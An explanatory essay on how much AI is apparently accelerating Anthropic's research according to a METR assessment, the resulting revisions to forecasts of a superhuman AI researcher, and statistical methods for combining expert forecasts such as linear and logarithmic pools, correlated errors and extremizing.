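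Anthropic's earlier writing provides some independent support. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of that document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of overall progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's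 early warning threshold.

### What caused the acceleration?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff guess that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people. They call this estimate subjective and think other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast if it accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, and 1.4 times as fast if it accounts for 40%.

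One rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to an improvement that OpenAI had already made. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The growth rate of Anthropic's scores did not roughly double until late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both accelerations. Nobody credited AI agents with the first one, because agents were not good enough then.

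This reading fits METR's admission about late 2025 and its doubts about the slow years before. It does not explain why METR's staff, who saw the internal data, think AI is the main reason the fast pace has lasted, but their reasons are redacted. If Anthropic only caught up, its scores should keep rising by about 29 points a year, whereas if AI is driving the acceleration, they should rise faster and faster as the models improve.

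dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a combination also fits well, with a jump at the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, the new one is 24, and a one-time jump of five points accounts for the rest of the 29. The following year would then bring 24 points instead of 29. (Anthropic had put Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models.) dprkay thinks METR's evidence rules out a jump with no change in slope, but not this combination. Epoch AI also had difficulty telling the possible shapes apart in its own data. It compared seven curves, including a single straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves that accelerate smoothly.

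By Naam's account, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in companies' spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of it came from AI. METR ruled out only training compute, so a company could still have sped up by hiring more people or buying more computing power for experiments. Xataka mentions hiring as one possible cause, and METR lists non-AI factors among the reasons it may have overestimated. Part of the disagreement may also be about labels, because the money a company spends on running AI agents is an input but buys help from AI.

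### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

She begins with effective compute, which grows through training compute and through better software. If s is the growth rate of software efficiency and c that of training compute, and only software speeds up, then a doubling of the total requires a new software rate s′ such that

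s′ + c = 2(s + c), and therefore s′/s = 2 + c/s

Cotra estimates this ratio at 2.5 to 3, which means training compute used to contribute between half as much as software and an equal amount. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Improving software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard economic equation that here makes research output proportional to the square root of labour. Speeding up software progress two- to threefold then takes four to nine times as much labour.

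Her last step allows for diminishing returns. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more uplift each month. She estimates that after several months of faster progress, the uplift has to be about 10. By this she means that each researcher has the equivalent of ten days to work in every calendar day. That is more than giving each researcher the output of a ten-person team, because ten people never get ten times as much done.

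The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that training compute used to contribute three quarters as much as software and that there are no diminishing returns. The last column replaces Cotra's square root with an exponent of 0.21, which is near the middle of the range in Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model.

| Acceleration due to AI | Software speeds up by | Labour uplift, exponent 0.5 | Labour uplift, exponent 0.21 |
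|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 1.7 | 2.2 | 5 | 45 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 120 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 20 | 1,300 |

An uplift of 120 is hard to believe because agents still need people to guide them. So if labour matters as little as Kwa assumed, either AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or it helps in ways the formula leaves out, such as choosing better experiments.

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 agrees surprisingly well with informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. They put their average uplift from the best internal model at about 12, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May,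 it objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. The agreement with the Slack polls adds little support for Cotra's figure, because METR's range for the acceleration is consistent with an uplift anywhere from 2 to 20 even with her exponent.

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the researchers, who build better models sooner. She calls the result a naive extrapolation, and it gives superintelligence within a year. Simple arithmetic shows how such a date can arise. Anthropic has just made as much progress in 12 months as used to take two years. If each further step of that size takes half as long as the one before, the steps take six months, three months and so on, and all of them fit into one year. If each step takes only 20% less time than the one before,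 the total is four years. A single measured acceleration is not enough to tell which ratio is right. METR's staff saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and they are not confident in it.

### How far off were the earlier models?

With mid-range values, Kwa's model has an uplift of 1.6 in January 2026, and uplift minus one doubles every 9.2 months. By October, uplift minus one has risen from 0.6 to 1.18, so the uplift is 2.2 and AI has automated 54% of research.

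That looks far below Cotra's 10, but the two figures measure slightly different things. Kwa counts only tasks that AI takes over and assumes people do the remaining tasks no faster than before. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly helps people with tasks they still do themselves, and Kwa's fraction leaves out that help. Cotra infers uplift from total progress, so her figure includes anything else that sped up research, such as new staff, unless it is subtracted first. Her exponent on labour is also more than twice Kwa's.

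A fairer comparison is between the rates of progress that each one implies. With an exponent of 0.21, an uplift of 2.2 makes software improve 18% faster than it would without AI (2.2^0.21), and effective compute grow about 11% faster. METR's estimate for the share due to AI is roughly 70%. If that is even roughly right, the mid-range version of Kwa's model predicted much too slow a pace, at least for Anthropic.

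Kwa (2026) had seen signs of this himself in a July note, which started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and every standard economic model he tried then gave a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. His own model gives 1.8 for the middle of that quarter. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

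Forecasters who extended the time-horizon trend also underestimated the pace of progress. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that research speed would double in early 2028, when models would have time horizons of about six months. METR thinks the doubling happened in 2026, when public models had time horizons of about a working week. The forecast was wrong mainly because it assumed AI would need a horizon about 25 times as long to double research speed, rather than because of how it extrapolated the horizon. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

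### The AI Futures Project moves its dates to 2027

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts less than three months before METR's assessment. The fastest version of its model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now take 1.7 as METR's central estimate, which they say is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

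Their new date of 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. Kokotajlo's median had been around the end of 2028, and thezvi quotes Eli Lifland as saying his own had been about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They reached the date by several routes.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
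|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Software uplift gained per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does, extended | late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

Most of these methods still assume steady growth and only replace the old rate with a newer one. Lifland and colleagues consider this cautious, because the extrapolations of research taste and of Anthropic's figures leave out any further speed-up from automation. But the newer rate is based on about a year of data, largely from one company, and if nostalgebraist's reading is right, part of it is a one-off.

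The first row uses the full model. The forecasters kept its parameter distributions and discarded every run in which AI was not speeding up progress by about as much as METR estimates. This is a simple way to apply Bayes' rule, but it leaves few runs. Of 10,000 runs that start with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 reach a speedup factor of 1.7 by November, and those have unusual parameter values. If the model's structure is wrong, the filter selects whichever values compensate for the error. When the forecasters also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

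Others drew weaker conclusions from the same evidence. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some forecasters are overreacting. He also asks why they needed METR's assessment at all, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. The assessment was much bigger news to people who had discounted those claims as self-interested than to people who had believed them and had already made most of the change to their forecasts.

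### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Since September, OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete internal research tasks of different lengths. The first release covered January to July month by month, and a November update extended the series and changed the method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam calculates from these figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

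Naam raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and because the agents' tools sometimes fail. He found that other reasonable adjustments would not change his conclusions much.

Naam then compares these times with what benchmarks suggest. Forecasters often convert a model's index score into a time horizon by assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. For instance, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam's conversions for the models at OpenAI and Google give 80% horizons of about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real ones. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the horizon by a factor of more than 100.

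Part of the gap comes from differences in who is timed. METR times skilled newcomers, and an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this and notes that the *AI 2027* forecasters had also said so. If the companies' figures reflect expert speed, dividing the gaps by ten reduces them to factors of 3.3 and 4.1. At one doubling every 110 days, closing them would take AI six to seven months.

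The mix of tasks matters too. Unlike METR's self-contained tasks, an OpenAI researcher's request may be vague and depend on a colleague's unfinished code. OpenAI's figures suggest that this affects short tasks as well as long ones. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon was probably between two and three hours, or roughly 8 to 11 times Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was only 5.5 times the 80% one. The larger ratio at OpenAI means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so many failures have little to do with task length. Unclear requests and broken tools are likely reasons. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures, because they make even one-minute tasks fail fairly often.

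The 33-fold gap is therefore a poor measure of how much benchmarks overstate AI's skill. But benchmarks are still poor forecasts of useful work, because a company has to deal with vague requests and broken tools whatever their cause.

Naam's critics can also reply that a constant 33-fold gap doesn't change the growth rate. The gap is five doublings, so at 110 days per doubling it delays every date by about 18 months. Naam accepts that exponential growth makes up for large gaps quickly. His stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. But at 110 days per doubling, the horizon should only have a little more than doubled in those four months. If researchers gave harder work to better agents, that could hide a rise of that size. This explanation will be much harder to defend if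 the slow growth continues for another year.

METR has tried another way to measure AI research on a real project. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on AI and spending on people yield the same improvement. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR estimated that cutting a further 1% takes a person about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, though it considers this very uncertain.

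Six AI models then worked on the project alone, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the ideas were usable but that many were unoriginal. The project's score is a measured time, so vague instructions cannot explain the weak results. The models started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times, with no easy gains left.

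Agents this unreliable could still have sped up Anthropic's research a good deal. A researcher can quickly check a failed attempt, discard it and run the agent again, so an assistant that fails half the time may save hours. METR's staff studied this kind of assistance, though at a different company, while the speedrun tested models that worked alone. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing success rates by task length.

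His argument is still relevant to the acceleration itself. METR's factor of 1.9 is the slope of a benchmark index, so quoting it as the speed of AI research assumes that benchmarks represent real work. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less sure about others. If benchmark gains only partly carry over to messy research, Anthropic's scores could rise twice as fast while its progress on such research sped up much less, and the uplift that Cotra derives from the doubling would also be smaller.

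## How does Bayesian aggregation of expert judgement differ from these shortcuts?

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's assessment of Anthropic or rerun a forecaster's intuitions. They do have forecasters' stated judgements, but these disagree. After METR published the assessment, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, while thezvi gave that year somewhat less than an even chance. A decision-maker who wants a single probability can average such numbers without any other information. Bayesian aggregation instead treats each number as evidence and applies Bayes' rule, which also requires a view of how reliable each forecaster is and how correlated their errors are.

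### An expert's forecast as a piece of data

In *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974), Morris set out what he presented as the first theory of consulting experts that fully agrees with the Bayesian view of probability. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of this literature, explains the central idea that consulting an expert is like performing an experiment. A forecast of 70% expresses what the expert knows, but the decision-maker treats it as an observation, like a reading from an instrument, whose meaning depends on how the instrument behaves.

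Suppose a decision-maker gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 10%, and an expert says 70%. The decision-maker thinks there is a 60% chance that this expert would give such a high number if AGI is coming by then, and a 20% chance if it isn't. These conditional probabilities, called the likelihood, are the decision-maker's model of the expert. Their ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/3 and the probability rises to 25%. If the expert were equally likely to say 70% either way, the ratio would be 1 and the decision-maker would stay at 10%.

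The same method works for dates. Morris (1977) proved in *Combining Expert Judgments* that a decision-maker should multiply their prior probability distribution by a calibrated expert's distribution, then rescale the result to sum to 100%. (Events that a calibrated expert calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time.) If the decision-maker expects AGI in 2034, give or take four years, and the expert says 2030, give or take two, the product of the two bell curves is centred on late 2030 with a spread of 1.8 years. The expert's forecast counts four times as much as the decision-maker's because a forecast's weight falls with the square of its spread.

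With several experts, the decision-maker also needs a model of their shared errors. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) modelled the errors as jointly normal and found that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to how strongly they are correlated. The example shows this if the decision-maker's own estimate is treated as a second expert's. If the experts' errors are independent, the best estimate is still late 2030. If the correlation is 0.5, it is exactly 2030, and the less precise expert has no influence. At 0.8 it is 2028.7, earlier than either expert's estimate, because the two then usually miss in the same direction and the one with the wider spread usually misses by more. So when that expert gives the later date, both dates are probably too late.

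### Combining 10%, 40% and 70%

An opinion pool, an idea that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) credits to a 1961 paper by Stone, is a fixed formula for combining forecasts. The linear pool averages the probabilities, and the logarithmic pool averages the log-odds:

linear: p = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

logarithmic: ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ wᵢ × ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

where pᵢ is the forecast of expert i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

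Suppose three experts give probabilities of 10%, 40% and 70% for the same event. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 40%, which is also the median. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds (1/9, 2/3 and 7/3), which is 0.56, or a probability of 36%.

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, worked out what Bayes' rule gives if the experts are calibrated, share a prior and make independent errors. Each expert's odds divided by the prior odds are the likelihood ratio of the evidence that this expert has found. Therefore

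final odds = prior odds × (o₁ / prior odds) × (o₂ / prior odds) × (o₃ / prior odds)

where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are the experts' odds.

If the common prior was 10%, the expert who still says 10% has found no evidence that changes the odds. The experts who say 40% and 70% have found evidence with likelihood ratios of 6 and 21. The final odds are 1/9 × 1 × 6 × 21 = 14, or a probability of 93%. If the common prior was 40%, the likelihood ratios are 1/6, 1 and 3.5, and the final odds are 7/18, or a probability of 28%.

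Bayes' rule gives 93% here, higher than any of the three forecasts, because two experts have each found a different reason to raise a low prior, and neither has allowed for the other's reason. No average with positive weights could reach 93%, because an average always lies between the lowest forecast and the highest. The experts' prior can't be determined from their forecasts alone, so the same three forecasts are consistent with both 93% and 28%. Kahn remarks that descriptions of Bayes' rule for combining forecasts often omit the prior. Multiplying the experts' odds without adjusting for the prior in effect assumes a prior of 50%, and gives 15%.

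*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) compares a decision-maker who sees only experts' forecasts with one who also knows how the experts' information arises. It proves that, as the number of independent and equally good experts grows, no formula for combining the forecasts can guarantee the first decision-maker a smaller shortfall relative to the second than always forecasting 50% would. The gap needn't close, because more experts help the second decision-maker too. This result is for the worst case over what the experts might know, and formulas can do much better on average.

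Kahn also covers experts whose errors go together. Suppose that they are equally good and that, once the outcome is given, every pair of log-odds forecasts has the correlation ρ. With n calibrated experts, the decision-maker should raise each likelihood ratio to the power

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

before multiplying. For the three forecasts above, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Common prior 10% | Common prior 40% |
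|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 35% |
| Approaching 1 | 36% | 36% |

The last row is the logarithmic pool. As the correlation approaches 1, the three weights add up to 1 and the prior drops out, leaving the average of the log-odds. Bayes' rule therefore gives an equally weighted logarithmic pool for calibrated experts who have all seen nearly the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives Bayesian justifications for generalised versions of both the linear and the logarithmic pool.

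Kahn tested the formulas on ten simulated experts. When the experts' errors were independent, multiplying likelihood ratios did as well as the full model, and averaging did clearly worse. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging did as well as the full model, while the scores for multiplying likelihood ratios, which assumes independence, fell sharply. If experts' errors are strongly correlated, a plain average is therefore much safer than a Bayesian calculation with the wrong model of those errors.

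### Choosing between pools

A pool is a heuristic in the sense that it ignores relevant information, namely the prior, the experts' reliability (unless the weights express it) and their shared errors. Different pools also ignore different parts of the forecasts themselves. If the most sceptical of the three experts says 0.1% instead of 10%, the median stays at 40%, the linear pool drops to 37%, and the logarithmic pool drops to 10%. The logarithmic pool drops so far because it averages log-odds, and on that scale the step from 10% to 0.1% is larger than the step from 10% to 90%. This large drop is right if the expert has strong evidence, but wrong if the expert typed a small number without much thought. An expert who says 0% forces the logarithmic pool to 0%, whatever the others say.

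Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed and classified the many pooling rules that statisticians had proposed. The rules differ in whether the result depends on updating on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose METR publishes a result with a likelihood ratio that all three experts accept as 4. Updating the linear pool's 40% gives 73%. If the experts update first, their probabilities become 31%, 73% and 90%, which average 65%. The logarithmic pool gives 69% in either order. Statisticians call a rule externally Bayesian if the order doesn't affect its result.

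Some forecasters adopt the logarithmic pool, which averages log-odds, partly on trust. In *Why do you choose an arithmetic mean for aggregating these estimates?*, a forum discussion of a nuclear-risk forecast, a commenter recommends averaging log-odds by default. The commenter says that it seems to work better in practice, that Bayes' rule makes log-odds the natural unit of evidence, and that theoretical arguments support it, but admits that their details are hard to follow. A reader who copies this advice is using the pool as a conventional assumption.

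### How many independent experts are there?

The correlation formula also shows how much a crowd is worth. If n experts estimate a date with errors of variance σ², and every pair of errors has the correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m independent experts has a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal if

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.5 provide as much information as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent experts. Five such experts provide as much as 1.67, so the other 15 together add the equivalent of less than a quarter of an independent expert. Adding more experts can never bring the total above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

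| Correlation | 5 experts | 20 experts | Unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) developed this analysis in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper limits as remarkably low. The result surprised other statisticians enough that Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) wrote *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* to make it intuitive.

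Real forecasts behave in much the same way. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) averages professional economists' forecasts and finds that the gains diminish sharply as the group grows, which a single common correlation can explain. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) reports that adding forecasters beyond about 30 makes no difference for methods that treat forecasters' differences as measurement error.

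### Forecasters who read the same chart

Experts can make similar errors without copying one another. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) derived the correlation between two judges from five quantities, such as how many cues (pieces of evidence) they use and how reliably they use them. The correlation among the cues mattered most. Forecasters of AI progress have few cues, and many forecasters extend METR's trend line.

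METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 has an interval from 104 to 158 days, which implies a typical error of about 14 days. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon to one working year takes 8.55 doublings, so this error shifts the forecast date by about four months for everyone who extrapolates this trend. If each forecaster also adds an independent error of the same size, for example by misjudging how the trend will change, half of each forecaster's variance is shared, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging 20 such forecasters reduces the typical error from 5.5 months to 4. If all 20 had independent evidence of the same quality, the average would have a typical error of 1.2 months.

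The 20 dates differ only because of the independent errors, so they scatter by about four months. Someone who treats that scatter as the uncertainty of independent estimates will conclude that the average is accurate to within a month. The scatter doesn't reveal the shared error, which stays hidden until new data arrive. This happened with Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, which used the same estimate of algorithmic progress.

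In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) studied how a decision-maker should update when experts' judgements are dependent because they share information. The decision-maker has to count the shared information only once. Suppose two forecasters both started from 2035 and moved their dates two years earlier after reading METR's chart. One also saw a company's internal data and moved another three years earlier, while the other knew of a chip shortage and moved one year later. Their forecasts are 2030 and 2034.

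If the effects simply add up, all the evidence together gives 2035 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2031. The average of the two forecasts is 2032, because it includes the chart in full but only half of what each forecaster alone knows. Adding both forecasters' changes to 2035 gives 2029, which counts the chart twice. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) analyses the general case. Adding up the changes is efficient when the forecasts are independent, but the weights have to shrink as the overlap grows. For two equally informed forecasters, its formula gives the same weight as Kahn's, 1/(1 + ρ). A decision-maker who knows what each forecaster has seen can do better still by separating the pieces of evidence, as in the example, so a forecast published with an explanation is more useful to a Bayesian than a date alone.

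Forecasters also read each other's forecasts. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who see some of their colleagues' forecasts and revise their own before they report. Suppose Anna exchanges forecasts with both Ben and Carl, but Ben and Carl don't see each other's. If each reports the average of every forecast they have seen, including their own, the average of the three reports gives Anna's original forecast a weight of 44% and the others' 28% each. Hers gets more weight because more people saw it, even though her information is no better than theirs. Kokotajlo similarly lengthened his estimate of a doubling time out of respect for colleagues who expected slower progress. This may have improved his own forecast, but a reader who then averages it with his colleagues' forecasts counts their views again.

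### Why forecasters rarely estimate the correlations

The theory does not specify the correlations between experts' errors. Twenty experts form 190 pairs, and each pair could have its own correlation. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, recounts Winkler's suggestion to estimate the correlations from past errors together with a prior on the whole table of variances and correlations. There are no past errors to use when forecasting the arrival of AGI.

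Learning a nearly optimal rule for combining forecasts can take an enormous amount of data, even where outcomes are plentiful. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that the number of past cases needed grows exponentially with the number of experts if their information can be correlated in any way. If their information is independent given the outcome, the number needed to come within ε of the best possible accuracy grows only as 1/ε², however many experts there are. Most people who combine AI forecasts don't have enough data for the general case and can't claim that their experts' information is independent in this way.

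Statisticians often assume that all pairs of experts have the same correlation, which for 20 experts reduces 190 unknowns to one. This is also a simplification, and someone still has to choose the correlation. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that simple methods perform well when track records are short. One explanation it gives is that estimating skill and correlation introduces error. *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) says that expert judgement is especially valuable where hard data are limited. In those cases, however, nobody can measure how good the experts are.

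### Extremizing

Extremizing is a correction that pushes a pooled probability away from 50%, using only one extra number. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) gave two grounds for it in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. First, random errors in forecasts near 0% or 100% have more room to fall towards 50% than away from it, so they pull the average towards 50%. Second, each forecaster has only part of the group's information and is rightly more cautious than someone who had all of it would be.

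Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used one parameter, a, and tested the method on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts:

pooled log-odds = a × (average of the experts' log-odds)

With a = 1, this is the logarithmic pool. With a = 2, forecasts of 70%, 75% and 80% combine to give 90%, and the combined value of the forecasts of 10%, 40% and 70% falls from 36% to 24%.

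In Kahn's model, if the experts are calibrated and their common prior is 50%, Bayes' rule gives the same formula with a = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent experts that the group is worth. A decision-maker who thinks that 20 experts have a correlation of 0.5 should set a to 1.9, or to 1.2 if the correlation is 0.8. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) similarly concludes that the right amount of extremizing should rise with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity, and should fall if they collaborate, share resources or face a harder problem. Forecasters of AGI share much of their evidence and face a very hard problem, so these results suggest extremizing their forecasts only a little.

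For AGI, the direction is a bigger worry than the amount. A common prior other than 50% changes the formula to

pooled log-odds = prior log-odds + a × (average log-odds − prior log-odds)

which pushes the result away from the prior instead of away from 50%. If the common prior in the example was 10%, setting a to 2 gives 74%, compared with the 24% from the simple version. A forecast of 36% is low compared with a coin toss but high for an event that everybody thought very unlikely at first. Someone who extremizes probabilities of early AGI without considering the prior may push them the wrong way.

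The method does well in tests on questions with known answers. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) compared several versions by their Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a probability and the outcome. The best simple version first corrected each forecast for typical over- or underconfidence and then averaged the log-odds. It improved the score by 26.7% over plain averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. But fitting the correction requires settled questions, so nobody can fit it to forecasts of AGI. Using a value from other subjects assumes that AI forecasters share information to about the same degree as forecasters in those subjects.

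A model that Satopää and three co-authors published in 2021 splits forecast error into bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to be too high or too low on average. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. Information is whatever makes forecasts higher for events that happen than for events that don't. Averaging mainly removes noise. Suppose forecasters place a milestone three years too late on average and also scatter by four years at random. One forecaster's typical error is √(3² + 4²), or 5 years, and the average of 20 has a typical error of 3.1 years. Adding more forecasters would barely help, since nearly all the remaining error is bias. To reduce it, the forecasters would have to find out why their dates are too late, as Crox did when he checked the growth rates behind two models from the early 2020s.

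### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference* (2022) states the rule:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score

Experts usually give a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value for each quantity. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, and for a calibrated expert the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.6, while an overconfident expert with 5 true answers in each interval scores about 0.0001. The information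 score is higher for narrower ranges, but it differs far less between experts, so the overconfident expert gets almost no weight.

AI forecasting could supply seed questions. New benchmark scores and time horizons come out several times a year, and Cotra's forecast for the record time horizon at the end of 2026 has a suitable form because it includes a 20th and an 80th percentile. But each forecaster would need to give a dozen or more fairly independent answers before the scores meant much. If a single surprise in 2026 pushed every horizon and benchmark above expectations, 20 questions about that year would provide about as much evidence as one. Predicting next year's benchmarks well also may not indicate better judgement about when AI will replace researchers.

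Some organisers weight experts by citation count, or let the experts decide among themselves whose opinion should count most. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of AI researchers, found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected AI to outperform people at every task, so weighting by citations would have made little difference there.

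### What surveys and platforms use

In practice, AI forecasts come from simple pools of expert judgements. Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016. Each gave three points, such as the years by which the chance of AGI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The survey team fitted a gamma curve (from a flexible family of curves for waiting times) to each person's points, then averaged the curves year by year. This equal-weight linear pool is easy to interpret, but it can produce a forecast that nobody holds. If half the respondents are nearly certain that AGI will come before 2030 and the rest are nearly certain that it won't, the pool gives about a 50% chance that it will.

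In 2019, a second team, including some of the same researchers, ran a similar survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). They had planned to combine the forecasts in the same way, but instead took the median of each of the gamma curve's two parameters, shape and scale, across all respondents. They cited evidence that this method is more accurate, and noted that it is less sensitive to outliers and easier to compute. However, it can produce a forecast that nobody holds. Suppose three respondents have shapes of 1, 2 and 4 and scales of 20, 60 and 30. The average wait on a gamma curve is the shape times the scale, so they expect waits of 20, 120 and 120 years. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 30, so the combined curve has an average wait of 60 years.

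For the 2019 answers, the two pools gave nearly the same median year, but the new pool's curve rose more steeply, leaving less probability for very early and very late dates. Zhang and colleagues also applied the new pool to the 2016 answers. This moved the year with a 50% chance from 2061 (45 years after the survey) to 2058. The published medians therefore moved one year earlier between the surveys, from 2061 to 2060, while the medians from the new pool moved two years later, from 2058 to 2060. Neither change means much, since the two surveys also defined the milestone differently.

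The surveys contain other conventions. Some respondents had to give a year for each probability, and others a probability for each year. The wording changed the answers considerably, and Grace and colleagues averaged the two because they had no clear evidence on which was more accurate. The gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it cannot represent a belief that the milestone may never come. Zhang and colleagues warn that this probably makes their pooled curve steeper. Equal weights make the result depend on who replies. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected the milestone 44 years earlier than those who had studied in North America.

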